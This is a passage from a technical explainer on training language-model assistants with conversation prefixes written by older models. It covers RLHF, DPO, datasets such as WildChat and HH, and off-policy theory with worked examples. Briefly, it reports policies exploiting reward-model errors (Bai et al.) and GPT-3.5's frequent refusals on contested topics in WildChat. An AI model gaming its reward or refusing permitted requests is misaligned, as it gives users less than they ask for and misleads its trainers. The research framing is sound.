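# Training language model assistants on conversations begun by another model

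## What is a conversation prefix, and why did another model write it?

A language model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes one reply at a time, and each reply depends on all the earlier messages in the conversation, both the user's and the assistant's. These messages are the conversation prefix. In ordinary use, the assistant wrote its own messages in the prefix, but in training they often come from a different model, usually an older one. Developers take a conversation someone had with that model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and train the new model on the reply that should come next.

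Training on prefixes written by another model takes few resources, works with standard tools and goes back to at least 2022. But it creates a mismatch between training and use. In use, an assistant continues conversations that contain its own phrasing, omissions and mistakes, along with users' responses to them, whereas in training the earlier assistant turns come from another model.

### Policies, reward models and preference training

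A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply in each conversation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, such a rule is called a policy. Here π denotes the policy being trained, and π(y | s) is the probability it gives to reply y after prefix s. The data-collection model, β, is the policy that produced the assistant turns in the stored conversations.

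Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it to imitate good example replies. Preference training comes after that. People (or other models) compare two replies to the same prefix and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score r(s, y), and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that reply A beats reply B:

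$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(s,B) - r(s,A)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 2 means that the reply with the higher score should win about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the policy so that its replies earn high scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

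The first term is the average score. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model π_ref. KL measures how far apart the two models' distributions over replies are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The policy generates the replies y, but the prefixes s come from a stored dataset D, which training does not change.

Three algorithms come up constantly in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has the policy generate replies, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, and limits how far any one update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates several replies to the same prefix and compares each with the group's average, which removes the need for a second network to estimate the expected score. DPO dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023),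 in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed, one can reach the same objective directly from stored pairs, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid s)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid s)}\right)$$

where y_w is the preferred reply, y_l the rejected one and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

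### From one conversation to many training examples

If the user's messages are x₁, x₂, … and the assistant's replies are y₁, y₂, …, the prefix before the second reply is (x₁, y₁, x₂), and the prefix before the third is (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃). A conversation with n replies contains n prefixes, so it yields n training examples.

Suppose a user once asked an older model for a week of cheap dinners. The model produced seven recipes, two of them with peanuts. The user wrote back that a child in the house is allergic, and got a corrected menu. Then the user asked for a shopping list. That single conversation becomes the following:

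| Example | Stored prefix | Reply under training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request for dinners | A menu |
| 2 | The request, the old menu with peanuts, the message about the allergy | A corrected menu |
| 3 | Everything in example 2, the old model's corrected menu, the request for a shopping list | A shopping list |

At each of these points, the trainer can discard the old model's reply and have the current policy generate a new one, or use a stored pair of replies with a label. Either way, the prefix does not change. If the new policy learns from example 1 to ask about allergies before suggesting anything, examples 2 and 3 still contain the old model's suggestion of peanuts.

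*EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open model aimed largely at Italian users, describes this conversion. A conversation with n assistant messages becomes n preference examples, each with the full history up to the reply. Other pipelines keep only the last reply of each conversation. In *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), Gao, Zhan and colleagues describe this as the common way to apply single-reply methods to multi-turn data. Everything before the last reply becomes one long context, and the model trains only on the last reply. Both versions are static-prefix training, also called last-turn, single-turn or static context training.

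Most training examples made from a chat log can contain earlier turns from the old model, even if most of the conversations are only one exchange long. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a public log of 1,039,785 conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's models, with 2,639,415 exchanges in total. Only about 41% of the conversations go beyond one exchange, but the longer ones contribute more examples each. If every reply is converted into an example, about 61% of the 2.64 million examples include at least one earlier assistant turn from the old model, because only the 1.04 million opening replies have none.

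### Prefix, reply and reward data

Text is on-policy if the current policy produced it, and off-policy if another model or an older version did. This is separate from whether training is online, with new interactions collected as it runs, or offline, with a fixed dataset. A single training run draws on text from several sources, so it helps to classify each one separately.

In static-prefix training, a prefix is off-policy whenever it contains an assistant turn from another model. A prefix with only an opening message is not off-policy, because it contains no assistant text.

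Another model may also have written the reply that follows the prefix, depending on the training method. With PPO and GRPO, the current version of the model being trained has normally just generated the reply. DPO in its usual form uses stored pairs of replies, which any model may have written. In the EngGPT2 run, the candidate replies came from two models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, so neither the prefix nor the reply came from the model being trained.

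A reward model learns from comparisons between particular models' replies to particular prefixes, and its scores may mislead on other replies or prefixes. The best early evidence is in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first and checked them with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores kept rising without a matching rise in the second's. So a policy can exploit errors in its reward model even when every reply it trains on is its own. Off-policy reward data can still be useful, though. Nearly all of the comparisons involved models with 52 billion parameters, and policies more than fifty times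 smaller still improved.

Published labels can blur these differences. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), sorts methods by whether the current model generated the "trajectory", which in its notation means the output that follows a given prompt. That definition is sensible for a maths problem, but it also counts a PPO run on the tenth assistant turn of an old ChatGPT conversation as on-policy, even though another model wrote the nine assistant turns in the prompt.

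An experiment can also easily change several things at once. In one experiment by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained partly on data from newer models to one trained on an equal amount of data from the earliest model alone. This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but the prefixes, replies and reward model all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

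### The user was reacting to the old model too

The user's half of a stored conversation is partly a record of what people want and partly a response to whatever the old model had just written, as with the message about peanuts.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta, give a rough idea of how much. They used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat:

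| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| Initial request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| New attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| New attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

New attempts with feedback make up more than a third of follow-up messages, and 83% of all user messages after the fifth turn. A language model classified the messages, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The "new request" category also includes heavy reformulations of the original request, which may be reactions to the old model's responses. Still, the later a user's message comes, the more likely it is to be about the old model's shortcomings.

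This complicates a popular compromise, which is to keep the user's messages and have another model rewrite the assistant's. Jin and colleagues did this with a Llama model to avoid training on GPT output. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach for a Japanese model. Its developers deleted ChatGPT's text from WildChat because of OpenAI's terms of use and generated new assistant turns with a permissively licensed model. In the resulting prefixes, the user's messages still respond to the original model's replies, so a user may complain about a missing detail that the rewritten reply includes.

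Leaving the old turns in place also has a drawback, because the old model's habits stay in the data. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined the stance of WildChat conversations on a set of contested topics and found most of them neutral. In a sample of 500 neutral ones, 62% were refusals, which the paper attributes to GPT-3.5, and the other 38% were balanced treatments of the question.

### Where the stored conversations come from

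Bai and colleagues give the fullest account of how such data come about. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at every turn, and chose one with which to continue. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The models behind the interface changed over the project:

- The first was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it had a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues in front of it.
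- Next came the same kind of model with a filter, which typically generated 16 candidates and showed the one that a reward model scored highest.
- Last came a succession of models already trained with RLHF, which the team replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

For reinforcement learning, the team removed both replies from each stored comparison and trained the policy to generate a single reply to the remaining conversation. About 137,000 prompts came from the comparisons collected in the first two phases. A language model generated another 369,000 after being given about ten good human queries as examples. The stored conversations supplied just over a quarter of the prompts, which people tend to omit when they cite the paper as the standard case.

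Crowdworkers chose every assistant turn in the prefixes over an alternative, so the prefixes are not a representative sample of what the old models would produce. In the helpfulness data, crowdworkers continued with the more helpful reply, while in the data on harmful requests they deliberately continued with the more harmful one. A new model that trains on a late turn of a conversation from the harmful-request data therefore starts from a history of replies that people picked for being more harmful.

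Anthropic released much of this material as a dataset known as HH, which became a standard resource. Rafailov and colleagues used it to test DPO, with 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of replies from a large "although unknown" language model. DPO needs a reference model that resembles the source of the replies. They didn't have the original model, so they fine-tuned a public one, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred replies. This reduces the mismatch in the replies but not in the prefixes. Their test could not have revealed a problem with the prefixes, because they evaluated only on dialogues with a single exchange. The success of DPO on HH is therefore weak evidence that static prefixes do no harm in longer conversations.

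WildChat has since become the usual source of real conversations. Its users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for consent to release their chats. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, about 76% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 24% with GPT-4, so the assistant turns come from models that OpenAI has long since replaced. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations and users late in that period. It analyzes only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

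Several open reports from 2025 and 2026 describe where their multi-turn prompts come from, and the methods vary quite a lot. The developers of PLaMo 2 rebuilt the WildChat conversations, discarded the last assistant turn of each, and generated six new replies with their own models. The prefix still came from another model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes preference data made without any real users. A language model generated conversations of one to three turns, writing both the user's and the assistant's parts, and then produced the final reply twice to make a pair. After filtering, 105,128 conversations remained.

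The Olmo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes with their training data, are a case in between. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists multi-turn preference data among the additions to its chat model. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, describe one way to make such data. They took single user requests from WildChat, had GPT-4.1 generate related requests or paraphrases, and put these before the original as earlier turns. GPT-4.1 and a Qwen3 model wrote assistant turns for the fine-tuning data. The real request comes last so that any existing preference pair for it remains usable. Each user turn was generated independently, so the simulated user never reacts to anything, which is the opposite of the defect in WildChat.

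Graf and colleagues also point out that open recipes consist mostly of single-turn data. Where that is true, prefixes from another model can distort only a small part of the training mix.

The well-documented cases are mostly academic work and open models, so they don't establish what the largest commercial laboratories do today. Zhao and colleagues noted in the WildChat paper that the datasets used to tune assistants are often proprietary. The Anthropic paper, though detailed, describes the practice of 2022.

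### Why developers keep the old turns

The simplest reason is that the logs contain conversations with real people. Jin and colleagues compared 500 conversation contexts from their WildChat-based data with 500 each from HH and HelpSteer2, another annotated preference dataset. The average distance between contexts, measured in a numerical representation of their meaning, was 0.865 for WildChat, 0.848 for HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for HH. WildChat's lead over HelpSteer2 is small, but HelpSteer2 and HH both depend on paid annotation, while a popular service accumulates conversations just by running.

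If the new policy instead generates its own second turn, the user's stored third turn may no longer make sense, and a person or program has to supply another. Bai and colleagues wanted to train over several turns but put it off because it would have required a separate model to produce the human side. Access to human users remains limited, and Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, still list single-turn training on stored conversations as the option that avoids simulation.

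Prefixes written by another model are also convenient. Training software treats a prefix as a long prompt, so any tool that trains a single reply will accept it unchanged. Gao and colleagues name this compatibility as the appeal of the method. Public preference data can be reused in the same way, and Rafailov and colleagues say that in practice one would like to reuse it rather than gather new judgments.

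Bai and colleagues saw an early sign of this drawback while training their final models. They tracked progress by having the policy add one reply to held-out conversations that other models had begun, then scoring the result with the reward model. By these scores, the models had improved much more than crowdworkers later reported after talking to them from the first message onward. When the team scored those live conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. The crowdworkers' messages had changed along with the assistant's earlier turns, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the old model's text. But it does show that a policy can look better when continuing other models' conversations than it is when writing every assistant turn itself.

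## What does training on fixed prefixes optimise?

Anthropic's policies looked better when they continued other models' conversations than when they wrote every assistant turn themselves. The two settings average the same reward over different conversations, and training on fixed prefixes optimises only the average over conversations begun by other models. This sometimes raises the other average just as well, depending on how much the policy can infer from a prefix and how far it has diverged from the model that wrote the earlier turns.

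### The true objective and the static-prefix objective

Take a conversation with H assistant replies. Gao and colleagues treat it as a decision process in which the state is the transcript so far and the action is the next reply. The user then responds, with some randomness, and the longer transcript becomes the next state. Write d_h^π(s) for the prefix distribution at turn h: the probability that prefix s comes up at that turn when π has written all the earlier replies. The average total reward that π earns in a conversation, called its return, is

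$$J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s,y)\,]$$

If a reward model scores only the finished conversation, r is zero until the last reply. Static-prefix training on every reply in a log maximises this instead:

$$J_{\text{static}}(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\beta},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s,y)\,]$$

Training on only the last reply of each conversation keeps just the final term of the sum. Both formulas omit the KL penalty.

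The two objectives differ only in the superscript on d, but this causes two defects. First, the prefixes come from the wrong distribution, so situations that β often encountered count heavily even if π would seldom encounter them. Second, the objective is single-turn. Since d^β doesn't depend on π, the policy's reply at turn 1 can't change the prefix it gets at turn 2, so training neither credits nor penalises an early reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation.

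The gradients, which give the direction in which training pushes the policy, separate the two. Let Q_h^π(s, y) be the total reward to expect from turn h onward if the assistant sends y and π writes the rest of the conversation. Then

$$\nabla J = \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi}} \Big[ \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid s)\; Q_h^{\pi}(s,y) \Big]$$

$$\nabla J_{\text{static}} = \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\beta}} \Big[ \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid s)\; r(s,y) \Big]$$

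The formula for ∇J is the standard policy gradient, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, state for decision processes in general. Static-prefix training puts d^β where d^π should be, and r where Q^π should be. A trainer can correct either one alone:

| | Score only the next reply | Score the rest of the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefixes from β** | Static-prefix training | Start from an old prefix, then let π finish the conversation |
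| **Prefixes from π** | New conversations, trained one reply at a time | The true objective |

The single-turn objective can favour the worse reply even when no assistant text precedes it. In the earlier example of the user who wants a week of cheap dinners, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a menu sent straight away scores 0.6, and the corrected menu sent after the user mentions the allergy scores another 0.6. Asking about allergies first scores only 0.3, because the user has nothing to cook yet, but the menu that follows scores 1.0. Asking first therefore has the higher total over the conversation, 1.3 against 1.2, but the single-turn objective favours sending the menu because it compares only the first replies, 0.6 against 0.3. New prefixes would not help here, since the prefix is just the user's opening message.

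Correcting only the horizon leaves a different problem, because the policy is then optimised for its long-run value from states that another policy reached. Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) call this the "excursions" objective in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*. It is the right objective for a policy that will take over partway through, but they consider it inappropriate for a replacement policy that will run from the start, as a new assistant does.

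### When the source of the prefixes makes no difference

If the policy's reply to one prefix doesn't constrain its replies to others, the static objective is a sum of terms that can be optimised separately, one per prefix, each weighted by that prefix's frequency in the data. The best reply to a prefix is then the same whether the prefix makes up 10% of the data or 0.01%. Any weighting that gives every prefix positive weight therefore has the same optimum.

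If training averages the KL penalty over the same prefixes, the best policy still doesn't depend on how often each prefix s appears. It gives each reply y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | s)·exp(r(s, y)/λ), which doesn't include the frequency of s. The same reasoning applies to long-run values. Kakade and Langford note that some policy is optimal from every starting state at once, so it is optimal for any distribution of starting states.

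Graves and colleagues give a version of this as a formal proposition: if the gradient is zero separately at every state, the policy is at a stationary point under any weighting of the states. They add that the weighting can still affect how fast training reaches that point.

This result removes only the problem with the prefix distribution. Even a policy that gives the best next reply to every possible prefix may never ask about allergies.

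It also needs coverage, the condition that the training data gives some probability to every prefix a good policy would reach. Gao and colleagues define it through two ratios, which for data from β become

$$C_s = \max_{h,s} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\beta}(s)}, \qquad C_y = \max_{h,s,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\beta(y \mid s)}$$

where π* is the good policy that training hopes to match. Coverage holds if both ratios are finite. C_s concerns the prefixes and C_y the replies. When the policy being trained generates its own replies, as in PPO, that policy takes β's place in the second ratio, but the prefixes still come from β.

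Language models normally satisfy the strict definition, because they assign some probability to nearly every string of tokens and this keeps the ratios finite. But the ratios can still be extremely large. A log of a million conversations contains hardly any of a new policy's prefixes word for word, so in practice the policy has to generalise from similar ones.

The size of the ratio matters more than whether it is finite. Kakade and Langford prove a bound in which the ratio multiplies the improvement still possible on the training states. Suppose better replies could still gain an average of 0.01 over the training prefixes, all of it on one kind of prefix that makes up 1% of the data. The policy then loses a full point per reply on those prefixes. If a good policy would meet them 30% of the time, the ratio is 30 and the average loss in use is 0.3, so the assistant fails in nearly a third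 of its turns even though training looks almost finished.

No real policy chooses its reply to each prefix separately, because the same parameters produce all the replies. Changing them to improve the replies to one prefix also changes the replies to others. Kakade and Langford warn that the policy in a restricted class that performs best on one distribution of states may perform poorly on the distribution of interest. How restricted a large language model is depends on the task. It may be hardly restricted at all in choosing the tone of a reply, but very restricted in judging whether a difficult proof is correct.

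### "Are you sure?"

Suppose an assistant has answered a question and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The assistant can keep its answer or revise it. It scores 1 for keeping a right answer or revising a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The conversation ends after this reply, so the reward for that reply is the correct goal, and any harm from training must come from the source of the prefix.

Suppose the policy cannot tell whether the earlier answer was wrong. If it was wrong with probability p and the policy revises with probability q, the expected score is

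$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

which rises with q when p is above one half and falls when p is below it. Let β's answers be wrong 60% of the time. On β's prefixes, always revising scores 0.6 and always keeping scores 0.4, so training teaches the policy to always revise. But the new policy's own answers are wrong only 20% of the time. On its own prefixes the learned rule scores 0.2, and always keeping would have scored 0.8. The new assistant abandons correct answers because the old model was usually wrong.

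If the policy can tell the two cases apart, the loss disappears. It revises wrong answers and keeps right ones, scoring 1 on either model's prefixes. Its check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that it identifies right and wrong answers equally well:

| Accuracy of the policy's check | Rule learned on β's prefixes | Score in use | Best possible score in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | Always revise | 0.2 | 0.8 |
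| 70% | Follow the check | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 90% | Follow the check | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | Follow the check | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the check is 70% accurate, it is worth following on β's answers, but the new policy's own answers are good enough that it would do better to always keep them. At 80% accuracy and above, there is no loss. So the damage should be worst on questions where the model is poor at checking answers, and it should shrink as models get better at judging text already in their context.

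In reinforcement learning, state aliasing occurs when a policy cannot distinguish between different states. *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) gives a three-state counterexample in which the policy cannot distinguish two of the states, and two established off-policy methods converge to the wrong solution. The later paper by Graves and colleagues proves this for one of the methods. Methods of this kind have nonetheless worked surprisingly well in practice, and Graves and colleagues think one reason is that large neural networks can fit a good action to each state. Language models may often be able to do this too.

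The analogy is imperfect because a language model sees the earlier answer. The two transcripts differ, and the aliasing arises because the model can't use the difference. The model might also recognise β's writing style. Training could then teach it to revise answers that look like β's, but wouldn't determine what it does with answers that look like its own, because no training example contains such an answer.

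### How errors compound in imitation

Papers on multi-turn training often make a stronger claim, that errors grow with the square of the conversation's length. The claim comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions from recordings.

The standard statement is in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the states the expert visits, and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, then over H steps the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. The learner has H chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that, it may be in a state that no recording covers, where it could go wrong at every remaining step, up to H steps in all.

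Errors do compound this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the one before. If the learner errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output, their formula gives about 0.52 expected mistakes over ten steps when the learner has to rely on its own outputs, compared with 0.1 if the steps were independent.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) describes how this happens in a self-driving car. In recordings of human drivers, a car that is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago, so a learner can predict the driver well by repeating the previous action. On the road, if the learner brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

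The remedy in Ross and colleagues' paper is an algorithm called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The learner's mistakes now lead to states that will soon be in the training data. If the learner's error rate on its own states is ε, the extra cost is at most uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to H, but if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as H and the guarantee is no better than before.

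The quadratic bound is a worst case, and later work has narrowed the conditions under which it applies. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so the error goes to zero and plain imitation is enough. If the learner can't represent the policy exactly, but the expert visits each state at least 1/C as often as the learner does, the learner does worse than the expert by at most CuHε. Quadratic growth is unavoidable only if the learner can't represent the expert's policy and the recordings also leave out states that the learner reaches. They found that common benchmarks fall into the easy regime and that plain imitation does very well on them.

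*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) qualifies the result further. It studies imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. For experts who always take the same action in the same state, it bounds the difference between the learner's and the expert's entire sequences of actions by a quantity that depends on the number of recordings and the size of the policy class, but not separately on the length of the sequence. Errors can compound, but even in imitation the total error does not always grow with the square of the length.

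### A quadratic bound for conversations

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, apply the same kind of analysis to dialogue. Their Theorem 3.1 compares the returns of any two policies, here π and β. At each turn, take the prefixes that β produces and measure how much the two policies' reply probabilities differ: add up the absolute differences over all possible replies, then average over prefixes. This deviation ε_h runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no reply in common. If no single reply can score more than R_max in absolute value, then

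$$|J(\pi) - J(\beta)| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H - h + 1)\, \varepsilon_h$$

The proof bounds the distance between the two prefix distributions at each turn. At the first turn they are identical, because the assistant hasn't said anything yet. Each turn can widen the gap by at most that turn's deviation. The user's response cannot widen it, because both policies face the same users, and passing two distributions through the same random process never moves them further apart. So the gap at any turn is at most the sum of the earlier deviations. The two policies also reply differently at the turn itself, which adds that turn's deviation to the bound. Multiplying this total by the maximum reward and summing over turns gives the theorem. A deviation at the first turn counts H times, since it can affect every reply from then on, and one at the last turn counts once.

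With five turns and a deviation of 0.1 at each, the sum is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), so the bound is 1.5 times the maximum reward per turn. With ten turns, the bound is 5.5 times that maximum.

The theorem doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that errors in static-prefix training compound quadratically. It puts an upper limit on the absolute difference between two policies' returns, however the developers trained them, so it covers improvements as well as losses. In imitation, a deviation from the expert is an error by definition, but in preference training β is just the old model, and the purpose is usually to deviate from it.

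For example, suppose that in a two-turn version of the "are you sure?" conversation, the first answer also scores 1 if it is right, and β always revises when the user asks. R_max is then 1.

| Policy | Static-prefix score | True return | Theorem 3.1's limit on the difference from β |
|---|---|---|---|
| β: wrong 60% of the time, always revises | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| New policy: wrong 20% of the time, always revises | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
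| New policy: wrong 20% of the time, always keeps | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The static-prefix score ranks the two new policies in the wrong order, so training on β's prefixes would select the one that always revises. That policy gives much better first answers than β but loses the entire gain at the second turn. The theorem does not reveal this serious failure. Its limit is lower for the policy that gains nothing (1.6) than for the one that gains 0.6 (3.6).

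The bound is also uninformative when deviations are large. With rewards between −R_max and R_max, two policies' returns over five turns can differ by at most 10 R_max, and the theorem's limit exceeds that once the deviation reaches about 0.67 per turn. Deviations between real models are probably far larger, because the measure compares whole replies word for word. Two models that give the same advice in different words have almost no replies in common, so their deviation is close to 2.

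A more relevant bound follows from the same proof. The distance between π's true return and its static-prefix score is at most

$$R_{\max} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H - h)\, \varepsilon_h$$

because the same policy writes the scored reply in both cases and only the prefixes differ. For five turns and a deviation of 0.1, that is 1.0 times the maximum reward. This does bound how misleading the training score can be, and it too grows with the square of the length. But it is still only a ceiling. The paper's experiments with simulated users are separate evidence, and the theorem can't say what they would find.

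Wang and colleagues' explanation of the compounding is more persuasive than the theorem. In it, a maths tutor makes a small slip, the student gets confused, and the tutor makes things worse because it never trained on that kind of conversation. But they assume that a model trained on static prefixes has seen only perfect histories guided by an expert. That is true of some datasets but poorly describes logs such as WildChat, in which users often had to ask again.

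### Close to the old model, old prefixes are nearly right

Older results in reinforcement learning are more encouraging about policies that stay close to β. They rest on the advantage A^β(s, y), the amount by which sending y after s and then letting β finish the conversation beats letting β write everything from s onward. Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns, which for a conversation of H turns reads

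$$J(\pi) - J(\beta) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,A^{\beta}(s,y)\,]$$

However, the prefixes have to come from π. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) replaces d^π with d^β and maximises the result. Data from the old policy, β, is then enough to estimate this surrogate objective. At π = β, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true return.

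Ignoring the change in prefixes does little harm when the policy is close to β, because the surrogate's error is the product of two small quantities. The first is the policy's average advantage at a given prefix, which is small because β's own average advantage there is zero. The second is the shift in the prefix distribution. For a policy that differs from β by 1%, the error is on the order of 1% of 1%.

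In the two-turn example, β's return is 1.0. The surrogate adds to this the effect of changing each turn while the other turn still follows β. Better first answers gain 0.4 at the first turn and lose 0.4 at the second, because β's habit of revising spoils them. Switching to "always keep" on β's prefixes loses 0.2. The surrogate therefore gives the best policy 0.8, but that policy's true return is 1.6. The surrogate is more accurate for a policy close to β. If the policy gives a wrong first answer 55% of the time and revises 95% of the time, its surrogate value is 0.990 and its true return is 0.995. Its static-prefix score is 1.04, which suggests an improvement over β when the policy is slightly worse.

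Static-prefix training fails even this close to β because it uses rewards for the next reply, whereas the surrogate uses long-run advantages. When π and β are nearly the same, they produce nearly the same prefixes, so the remaining defect is the single-turn objective. Training on prefixes from β is correct to first order only if the training signal includes what happens later in the conversation.

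However, being correct to first order doesn't guarantee fast progress. In the same example, the surrogate assigns no value to better first answers as long as β's revisions spoil them. Static-prefix training does improve those answers. If the trainer then collected prefixes from the improved policy, the benefit of keeping the better answers would show up in the next round.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version of the error bound for sequences of fixed maximum length, as in language models. The surrogate can overstate the true improvement by at most

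$$2\,\xi\, H(H-1)\, D^2$$

Here ξ is the largest possible total reward in absolute value, and D is half of Wang and colleagues' measure of deviation, at the prefix where it is largest. Qi and colleagues count tokens within one reply, but the same algebra works for turns because the probabilities of the users' responses cancel. With five turns and a deviation of 0.1 at every prefix, the bound is 0.5 times the maximum reward per turn. With a deviation of 0.02, it is 0.02 times that reward, whereas the limit in Theorem 3.1 falls only from 1.5 to 0.3 times that reward. The bound still includes the square of the length, but a small deviation now makes the whole term very small.

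These guarantees are still the stated basis of current methods, as in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), but practitioners don't follow them strictly. Schulman and colleagues said that the penalty their theory recommends would make the steps very small, so TRPO uses a looser limit on how far the policy may move.

These results give little reassurance to a developer training on old chat logs. In TRPO and PPO, the data comes from the policy just before the update. The old turns in a log may come from another company's model, several generations back, in which case the new policy is far from β before training starts. The KL penalty doesn't help, since π_ref is usually a different model from β, and neither do PPO's limits on each update. Qi and colleagues analyse a setting where the prompt is given and the steps are the tokens of a single reply, so their guarantee covers the tokens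 within that reply but not the source of the conversation before it.

### What changes when a reward model can score any reply

The imitation results assume that only the expert knows what to do, and that this knowledge is available only for the recorded states. A reward model removes much of that restriction because it can score any reply to any prefix, including one that no human annotator has seen. Gao and colleagues point out that a trainer can also easily try several replies to the same prefix by feeding the partial conversation back into the model.

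So the quadratic bound has no direct counterpart here. Its ε measures disagreement with an expert, and the static-prefix objective contains no expert. The new policy can learn replies far better than anything β wrote.

β's mistakes also become useful training material. When the old model has suggested peanuts and the user has objected, the new policy can practise the correction and get a score for it. In imitation, the expert seldom makes such a mistake, so the learner rarely sees how to recover. The benefit is limited by how similar the two models' mistakes are. A policy that fails in ways β never did gets no practice in recovering from those failures.

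DAgger also takes less work with a reward model, which automates the laborious step of having an expert label the learner's own states. DAgger still needs a user to respond to the new policy's replies.

As in imitation learning, good performance on β's prefixes does not guarantee good performance on π's. The reward model's scores may also be less reliable on π's prefixes if its training comparisons all followed β's prefixes. Regenerating the prefixes would not by itself correct this.

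How much carries over also depends on the algorithm. PPO and GRPO score newly generated replies, so they benefit fully from a reward model. DPO on stored pairs never scores a new reply, so it is much closer to imitation, and the old results on unfamiliar states apply more strongly to it.

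## How much does the source of the prefixes matter in controlled tests?

The theory limits how much harm another model's prefixes can do, but it doesn't determine the actual amount. The closest thing to a clean measurement comes from training runs by Gao and colleagues (ICLR 2025). Letting the policy write its own prefixes raised its average win rate by two to four percentage points. For two of the three algorithms they tried, who wrote the reply mattered more. Both comparisons are imperfect because the runs differed in more than the feature under test.

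### The design

Gao and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-it, Meta's instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and took opening requests from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. After each reply, they prompted a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-it, to pretend to be the user and write the next question.

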